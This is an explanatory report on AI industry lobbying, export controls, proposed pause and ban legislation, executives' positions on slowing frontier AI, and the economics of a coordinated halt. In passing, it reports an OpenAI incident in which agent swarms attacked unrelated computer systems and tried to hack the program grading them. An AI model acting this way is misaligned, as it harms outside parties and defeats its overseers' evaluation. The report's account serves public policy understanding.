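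The industry raised more than that $79 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had collected more than $140 million by April. White's online tracker at Citation Needed lists only $80.8 million in receipts for the network's super PACs. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors haven't paid yet, and some may have gone to Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the watchdog group filed in May, which accuses two of the network's super PACs of using shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

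### Chip exports

Nvidia's hardest public fight has been over where it may sell its chips. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The rule was fairly mild, since Nvidia could still have exported whatever Americans didn't want. But the act's supporters tried to put it into the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, so it had a good chance of becoming law.

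Congress rejected the chip export bill in December 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a "massive lobbying win". The White House also opposed the bill, so Nvidia was not solely responsible for its defeat. Supporters of stricter controls planned to try again with another bill, the SAFE Act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

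Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. That is more than twice what Nvidia reported spending on all its lobbying in 2025. Teter directed some of the work through the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board he has long sat on, so other chipmakers may have paid for part of it.

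Nvidia also courted the president. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, says that Nvidia donated to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, paid $1 million to dine with him. Nvidia later agreed to give the US Treasury 25% of its revenue from selling H200 chips in China in return for an export license.

The license deal measures Nvidia's stake better than its lobbying budget does. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of those chips, it would owe the government $2.5 billion, about 500 times its reported lobbying spending for 2025. Companies will evidently pay far more for reliable access to a market than they spend on lobbying.

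Export controls have also caused something close to a real pause. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic. The company's models went offline and it rushed to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI also had to wait for the government before releasing its latest model.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by only about $400,000 that quarter, less than five minutes of revenue at the rate it had announced in May. This may be partly because the controls came in the quarter's last month. A company facing an order from one department can also achieve more by sending its executives to talk to officials than by hiring extra lobbyists.

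### Data center moratoria

The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would halt data center construction nationwide, which would hurt Nvidia much more than the GAIN AI Act would.

Nvidia (2026) did not name the moratorium bill in its lobbying disclosure for January to March. It listed three export bills by number, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. Nvidia reported "no specific legislation" on energy, where a data center bill might appear. The moratorium was new and very unlikely to pass, so Nvidia may have given its lobbyists other priorities.

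Local moratoria are more common and more likely to succeed. Towns and counties usually adopt them for a few months or a year while they rewrite their planning rules. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, suspended new data centers for a year. A builder can often choose a site in the next county instead, which costs less than a long political fight. A national moratorium would remove that option, though a company could still build abroad.

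Data center developers may be finding it harder to move to the next county. Seventy percent of Americans oppose data center construction in their own area, according to a Gallup poll quoted in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Leading the Future set up a separate super PAC, Building the Future, to defend data centers. The new PAC began advertising only in mid-October and spent $2.5 million, according to Citation Needed, less than a third of what the network spent against Bores. Data center builders may have paid for local campaigns that don't appear in that figure. After losing nearly all the ballot measures, the industry has more reason to take moratoria seriously, and it may spend much more next time.

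### The superintelligence ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also warned that China would continue even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

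Castro did not discuss the bill's temporary pause separately or say whether a shorter halt would be acceptable. His point about China applies to both the pause and the ban, as people in the tech industry have told Casar. An international agreement might address it, but a shorter American pause would only limit how far ahead China could get.

AI companies help fund ITIF. *Our Supporters*, ITIF's list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past financial year, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association. OpenAI is not on the list. Anthropic funds both a think tank that opposes the ban and a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules.

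These donations do not show that any company asked for Castro's statement or agrees with it. Walmart, Pfizer and dozens of other firms outside the AI industry also give to ITIF, and $10,000 is a trivial sum for any of them. Still, a company that dislikes the ban can leave the criticism to a think tank and avoid explaining why it opposes banning something its own executives have called dangerous.

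### What companies spend on federal lobbying

The quarterly figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Nvidia's disclosure, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's first-quarter figure is an estimate based on the 15% second-quarter fall reported by The Next Web.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
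|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 7.0 | 5.99 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, while Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

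Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists early in 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Other industries lobby on AI too. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

None of these totals measures opposition to a particular bill. A company reports a single sum for the quarter and lists the subjects it lobbied on, but it does not have to say which side it took. Meta's list for the second quarter included online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure, so its large budget doesn't show that it opposes limits on frontier AI more than Anthropic does. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and might have been asking for stricter ones.

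Any effect of the ban's announcement is also hard to detect in total lobbying spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 22% more on lobbying from July to September than in the previous quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO. POGO's totals are higher than those in the companies' own filings, so its growth rate is more useful here than its dollar amounts. But lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic was already growing quickly, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill only a week before the quarter ended. POGO also cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, any of which could have prompted some of the lobbying.

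Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He is right about the general imbalance between companies and the public, but "all" is an exaggeration, since Public First raised tens of millions of dollars to support regulation.

### Would a serious threat bring out much more money?

The AI industry already spends tens of millions of dollars fighting modest rules. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against a man who had written a law about safety plans and incident reports. If companies treat every rule as the first step toward something worse, they may already be fighting about as hard as they can, so a ban might add little to their opposition.

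AI companies' political spending looks much smaller when compared with what they have to lose. The companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center, which valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. That is less than 0.01% of the two companies' combined value, although much of the money came from other people and firms, and some of it went to supporters of regulation.

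Suppose a ban would destroy a tenth of that combined value, or $200 billion. A campaign that cut the ban's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $200 million, more than all the donors gave combined. The companies could clearly afford to spend much more. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action equaled about five hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

However, companies in most industries spend far less on politics than they stand to gain or lose, so the gap is not good evidence that AI companies are saving a vast reserve to spend when a ban looks likely. The Waxman-Markey climate bill, which had a serious chance of passing, is a more realistic guide to what they might do. Companies spent $700 million lobbying on it, about nine times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections. That bill affected companies in almost every industry, but AI companies have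 much more money than most of those companies had in 2009.

The crypto industry has also shown how much a smaller industry will spend when it feels threatened. It spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from winning Ohio's 2026 Senate race. That was nearly as much as AI super PACs spent on all 68 seats they targeted, but Brown still won.

The industry could therefore spend several times more against a ban than it has spent on anything so far, and it probably would if the ban had a real chance of passing. It is less certain that the money would help. Leading the Future held back more than $20 million in a year when control of Congress was at stake, presumably because it thought more advertising would do its candidates little good or even hurt them. If a ban were popular, companies might rely more on private lobbying, lawsuits and threats to move abroad, which voters are less likely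 to notice.

The record so far doesn't show how much of the industry's opposition is to permanence and how much is to strictness, because the permanent laws that passed were mild and the temporary limits on data centers were severe but mostly local.

No ban on superintelligence or national pause on frontier AI has come close enough to passing to show the industry's full response. Casar's narrower bill against recursive self-improvement could be a better test in the next Congress if Republicans support it. Companies that lobby on the bill would have to list it in their quarterly disclosures, but they wouldn't have to say which side they took.

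## Which AI companies say they would accept a slowdown or halt, and on what terms?

No AI company seems to have endorsed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and none has offered to halt development regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic has gone furthest of the large developers. In December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would support a temporary pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX have backed slower development. Meta wants each company to decide for itself, and Nvidia's chief executive has told developers to go as fast as they can.

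| Position | Who holds it | Date | In their words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordinated limit | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | September 2026 | Labs already have a "strong natural incentive" |
| No coordinated limit | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | By mid-September 2026 | AI companies should "run as fast as they can" |
| Pacing | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September 2026 | "We must slow the pace" |
| Pacing | Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | Putting outside evaluators inside labs is a "great idea" |
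| Pacing | Elon Musk, SpaceX | September 2026 | Endorsed Amodei's essay |
| Pacing, at least as an option | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By July 2026 | Supports "the ability to slow down", as a Google colleague put it |
| A halt that also binds rivals and China | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 6 December 2026 | A "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" |
| A halt whatever rivals do | No company | | |
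| A permanent ban | No company | | |

Sanders and Casar quoted promises to stop from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those promises don't belong in the last two rows because each company would decide whether its technology had become too dangerous and when to start again. A company can make such a promise and still oppose any halt imposed by others.

### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguished pacing from a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would keep building better models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

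Amodei gave two reasons for wanting this now. The first was that since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up sharply. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the program that was grading it. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

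Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other developers.

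Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

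Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, ABC News reported. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to have models tested before release. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that can improve themselves. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

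Anthropic was therefore offering to let inspectors in regardless of what its rivals did, but not yet to slow down by any particular amount. Amodei also believed, according to the essay, that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", a condition that shareholders would like. A slowdown on those terms would hurt Anthropic's business much less than one that let its competitors catch up, which is partly why critics suspect such proposals serve the leading firms.

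Anthropic had already written in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a skeptical blog post, quotes the passage in full. According to Scientific American, the company said it would spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rival developers to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

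Amodei was much less supportive of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause in response. Musk signed the letter and launched his AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Amodei now says the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so there was little to study. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models if they had another year or two.

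His explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on what a pause would have cost. It also means his support for slowing down could fade if safety researchers ran out of useful work to do in that time.

### Amodei on a ban and on a pause

The day after the essay appeared, CBS broadcast an interview in which Amodei discussed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Long Yue's Chinese account for the news site Wallstreetcn, Amodei said a complete ban was not the right direction because people would never receive the technology's benefits, including medical breakthroughs. He found that unacceptable.

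This objection is about permanence, unlike the argument about China, and it is some of the clearest evidence that the head of an AI company would resist a ban more than a pause.

Amodei's own example, however, shows the harm a short delay can do. His father died of hepatitis C when doctors could cure about 40% of cases, and a few years later a new drug raised that to 95%. A pause of a few years could harm today's patients in the same way. Amodei must therefore think that a short delay can be worth the lives lost if it makes AI safe enough, but that an endless one can't be.

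Amodei's next essay on a pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt the last of these.

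Six days later, Amodei said he would support a pause after all, if China joined it. He wrote in a post on X late on Sunday 6 December that the American industry should not pause alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report. But if a "truly global, verifiable pause" included China, "then yes, we should do it", according to the fuller quotation in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought the chances were "very low", especially of keeping a pause in place for long, "but we should try". He estimated that a pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two.

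The two statements conflict less over whether a pause is "infeasible" than over whether it is "undesirable". A pause that China verifiably joined would remove only the first of his three reasons, the fear of losing to China, so that fear must have mattered most unless he changed his mind within the week. Either way, his opposition to a pause depends heavily on who it binds, whereas his stated objection to a ban would remain even if every country adopted it.

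The post cost Anthropic very little. By the earlier estimate, a two-year pause that delayed all the company's future profits would cost its shareholders about $320 billion. If the post made such a pause 0.1 percentage points more likely, the expected cost would be $320 million, less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. An executive would write such a post whether they sincerely wanted a pause or expected never to face one. However, the post makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to lobby against a global pause later.

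### Would China and Washington agree?

On 8 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered a question about Amodei's comments. She called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus, and said governments should act promptly to keep AI from getting out of control, The News International reported. In the remarks it quoted, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

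Other policies Amodei supports could make an agreement harder to reach. He said a global pause was less realistic than democracies slowing their own development while using security measures and export controls to hold China back. He thought China would also limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. In his second essay, he supported coordinating with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted China to stop while American companies were ahead.

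This scenario also sets Anthropic against Nvidia, whose most expensive known lobbying campaign was for the right to sell chips to China. Amodei backs three bills, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, as ways to restrain China, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nvidia might lose sales in China because of the export rules and in America because developers had slowed down.

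President Donald Trump has rejected calls to pause, saying restrictions would give China an edge. Anthropic's conditions for a halt therefore require agreement from the US government, which opposes the idea, and the Chinese government, which has not committed to it. Anthropic may well be sincere, but for now its conditions also mean that it does not have to stop.

### How far OpenAI, SpaceX and Google agree

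Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September essay almost immediately. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. ABC News reported that he welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards for advanced AI and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Altman conceded that companies don't need permission for some measures, such as inspecting models and fixing their faults. That removes the excuse that the law prevents companies from coordinating and that they would slow down as soon as Congress allowed it. But these measures fall far short of agreeing with Anthropic on how quickly to build new models.

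Musk's position is less clear. He signed the 2023 letter that asked for a halt, then started a competitor to the companies it was addressed to, and later endorsed an essay that rules out a halt. His support for pacing is weak evidence of what SpaceX would do if a law required it to stop.

Before Amodei's essay appeared, Hassabis had already supported having the ability to slow down. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named him among the industry leaders who supported this in her comment published with a July statement by AI employees. Supporting the ability to slow down is a weaker position than wanting to slow down now.

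None of this amounts to wanting a pause, although some reports have described it that way. The News International wrote in December that American technology giants were "advocating for pausing AI development", but most had asked for something much milder. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

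### Meta and Nvidia prefer to leave it to the market

Zuckerberg argued that companies do not need to coordinate, because customers will reject unsafe products. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he said (Kitson 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He also counted on legal liability to make companies pay for harm they cause.

Zuckerberg accepts pauses that companies choose for themselves. He said AI companies could stop development on their own if they had safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his view that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology. He rejects a halt that would apply to all companies alike, even though stopping alone would put a company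 at a greater disadvantage to its rivals.

His argument is strongest when an AI agent harms the customer using it. A business will drop an agent that deletes its files or ignores its instructions, so developers have good reason to fix such faults. The argument is weaker for the incident that worried Amodei, in which agents attacked outsiders. A customer whose agents finish the job may not notice or much care that they broke into someone else's computers.

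Victims could sue, but liability has limits when the damage is very large. Amodei estimated that a swarm of AI agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage by taking over the internet. Few companies could pay that much, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Anthropic has warned its investors that insurers might not be able to cover an AI catastrophe. In his second essay, Amodei defended liability but argued that it could not ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate", agreed on this point.

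*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Huang's advice that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" and places Zuckerberg closer to Huang than to Amodei. Later that month, Huang said that trust and innovation did not conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned".

Both men's views fit their companies' interests. Nvidia sells more chips when developers race, and Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a limit that preserved everyone's position would have kept it behind. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's lead doesn't make Amodei's wrong.

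### What employees have signed

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It has 1,386 signatures. The signers believe automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

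The statement calls for the means to slow down but leaves open whether anyone should use them, which probably helped it attract so many senior people. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta. Zuckerberg was therefore rejecting a coordinated approach that some of his most senior researchers had publicly taken seriously.

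The commenters wrote in a personal capacity, and some went well beyond the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must "coordinate to slow down the race" because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work "only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

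Individuals have also supported a ban, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who backed the Sanders bill, though neither company did. Employees usually own shares in their company, so they also have money at stake, but they may weigh it differently from outside investors. A company might find it hard to campaign against a pause that its researchers favored, because it can't easily replace them.

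### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Developers should monitor their models during training and use, and a separate internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should test the controls, and a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

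The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, which is presumably why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign the same document as Amodei. It creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn its terms into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The regular meetings could later produce an agreement on the pace of development, but the companies have not announced one.

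OpenAI had already paused some of its own work when its president, Greg Brockman, signed. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

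These were real halts, and OpenAI made them without waiting for its rivals. But each lasted about two weeks or less, and the September one was a response to a specific failure. OpenAI could also keep selling its products. On the day of the White House signing, it launched a range of new ones, including a personal assistant, at its annual developer conference. A developer can evidently tolerate an 11-day pause in training while its existing models stay on sale.

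Basu noted a New York Times report, published during the conference, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said the delay in OpenAI's stock market listing would last until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

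Anthropic slowed down in several ways before any law required it to. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and the evaluators have begun work. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

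Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may hurt its business more than the training delay, because customers can buy a competitor's newer model in the meantime.

The training delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the December post. If the delay pushed back all the company's future profits by six weeks, it would cost shareholders about 1.4% of the November valuation, or $21 billion. The true cost is surely lower, since existing models keep earning money, but it could still be far more than the expected cost of endorsing a pause that will probably never happen. Shareholders didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

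Competition seems to have limited another of Anthropic's measures. The company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, interpreted the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

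For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and can make no progress on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by 13%. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40%, and a 90-day wait would halve it. The real effects would be smaller, because engineers can keep working with older models. METR found in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast as they otherwise would. In this example, a 90-day wait would roughly cancel that gain, while a 14-day wait would leave most of it.

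Zuckerberg could cite Anthropic's measures as proof that a company can slow down on its own. Amodei could reply that Anthropic, acting alone, chose a delay of 14 days, a fifth of what he thinks is needed. Both would have a point, and 14 days may be about as long as the most willing large developer will delay without a rule that binds the others.

Amodei wants Congress to supply that rule. His second essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. Mowshowitz reported that under the proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Most of the industry's election money has gone toward a federal law that would override state laws. Anthropic is therefore asking for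 stricter rules than its rivals want, but its terms still allow frontier development to continue.

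## Why might a company gain from a halt that binds everyone?

A frontier developer that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. If its rivals have to stop too, it avoids that risk and saves money on training, so it could end up better off than if everyone had kept racing. It could still oppose a permanent ban, which would take away the profits it was racing for. Critics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want a coordinated slowdown mainly for its commercial benefits, and American competition officials have been wary of such a slowdown.

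### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers each decide whether to keep racing or halt temporarily. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of them, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival races | Rival halts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm races | 2 | 4 |
| Firm halts | 0 | 3 |

Suppose two AI firms each choose whether to race or halt, and a higher score means a better outcome for the firm. If its rival races, a firm scores 2 by racing and 0 by halting. If its rival halts, it scores 4 by racing and 3 by halting. Racing is better in both cases, so both firms race and score 2 each. If both halted, they would score 3 each, because they would save training costs and lower the risk of a disaster. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term in July to the leading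 labs, none of which could risk being the one to "pull the brake alone".

A law that made both firms halt would raise each firm's payoff from 2 to 3, so both have a reason to welcome it. Each would prefer a law that stopped only its rival, which would give it a payoff of 4. A company could therefore sincerely support a halt and still lobby for exceptions that suited it.

Suppose the law instead bans the technology permanently and leaves each firm with a payoff of 1. Each firm gets 1 less than it would from racing, so both oppose the ban even though it treats them equally. A binding rule stops rivals from taking a firm's share of the market, but the firm still loses if most of the market disappears.

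Two firms that compete quarter after quarter might halt without a law if each expected the other to resume racing as soon as it noticed cheating. With these payoffs, a firm that cheats gets 4 a quarter instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 2 from then on. If the firm gives each quarter four-fifths of the weight it gives the quarter before, cheating benefits it only if its rival takes at least four quarters to notice. Inspectors inside each company, as Amodei has proposed, would therefore make a voluntary halt easier to sustain. But the threat of renewed racing would not deter cheating if the first company to build superintelligence wins permanently.

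Each additional firm makes a voluntary halt harder. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compared such a halt to oil-exporting countries' joint limits on output. She doubted that AI companies would manage it, because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part and technology executives are too used to cutthroat competition.

### How beliefs about profit and danger change the numbers

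One set of assumptions that produces the payoffs of 2, 3 and 1 is as follows.

| | Both race | Both halt for a time | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Extra training costs | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss from a disaster | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The halt costs each firm 2 in delayed profits, but it saves 1 in training costs and reduces the expected loss from a disaster by 2. A firm that saw no danger would get 5 from racing, 4 from the halt and 1 from the ban. It would oppose both measures, and it would lose four times as much from the ban as from the halt.

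A firm would be indifferent between racing and halting if it thought the danger was half as great as in the table. It would be indifferent between racing and a permanent ban if it thought the danger was a third greater than in the table. It would prefer the ban to the halt only if it thought the danger was more than three times as great as in the table.

Beliefs about profit can also change a firm's position. If the firm expected to earn 7 by racing, the delay would cost it 3 in profits instead of 2, and it would gain nothing from the halt. If it could earn more than 2 from its existing products under a ban, it would prefer the ban to racing.

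Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, even in a disaster that ruins other companies or kills people. A company that considers only its shareholders will therefore take less of the potential harm into account than the public does. Executives and employees would suffer from such a disaster too, which may be one reason so many of them signed the July statement on pacing.

### Longer sales, fewer entrants and lower risks

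A halt that binds everyone would let developers sell their existing models for longer, because no rival could release a better one. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that then earns $200 million a month until a better one replaces it. If that happens after four months, the developer loses $200 million. If a halt keeps the model current for two years, the developer makes $3.8 billion. Competition between existing models would probably push prices down and shrink this gain.

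A halt can also discourage new competitors, particularly if it comes with licenses and tests. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs, provided its rivals' costs rise by more. Suppose a license costs every developer $100 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual sales spends 1% of its revenue on the license, while a newcomer with $200 million in sales spends half and probably gives up. If the newcomer's departure lets the large company raise its prices by 2% without losing customers, the large company collects an extra $200 million a year and comes out $100 million ahead after paying for the license.

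Large developers have reason to worry about newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling and called this a good sign for competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. Falling costs also make a barrier to entry more valuable to a company that already has a competitive model.

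Under a halt, a developer would also have fewer barely tested products to defend in court and more time to secure its existing ones. This matters more as liability rules become stricter. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A halt would not protect developers from lawsuits over models already on sale.

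### Who gains and who loses?

The game has only two developers, but a halt would also affect the companies that supply them and those that give similar technology away.

| Firm | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Keeps its lead and saves on training | Growth from its next model |
| Follower | Stops falling further behind | Its chance to overtake the leader |
| Hyperscaler | Can spend less on data centers | Rental income, and value of its shares in developers |
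| Chipmaker | Almost none | Sales of new chips |
| Neocloud | Almost none | Rent it needs to repay its loans |
| Maker of open-weight models | Time to catch up, if the halt exempts it | Its next model, and perhaps the freedom to publish it |

Much of the money developers would save in a halt would otherwise go to suppliers such as Nvidia. Hyperscalers could both lose and gain, since they earn rent from developers but also compete with one another to build data centers. A halt that binds everyone might let them all build less, as the analyst Gil Luria predicted in September. A neocloud with loans to repay would not get this benefit.

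Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. They have the most to fear from the rules that might come with a halt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed requiring companies with advanced models to meet strong security standards to protect the weights. A company can't protect weights from theft if it gives them away, so the rule could end open publication of advanced models unless it made an exception.

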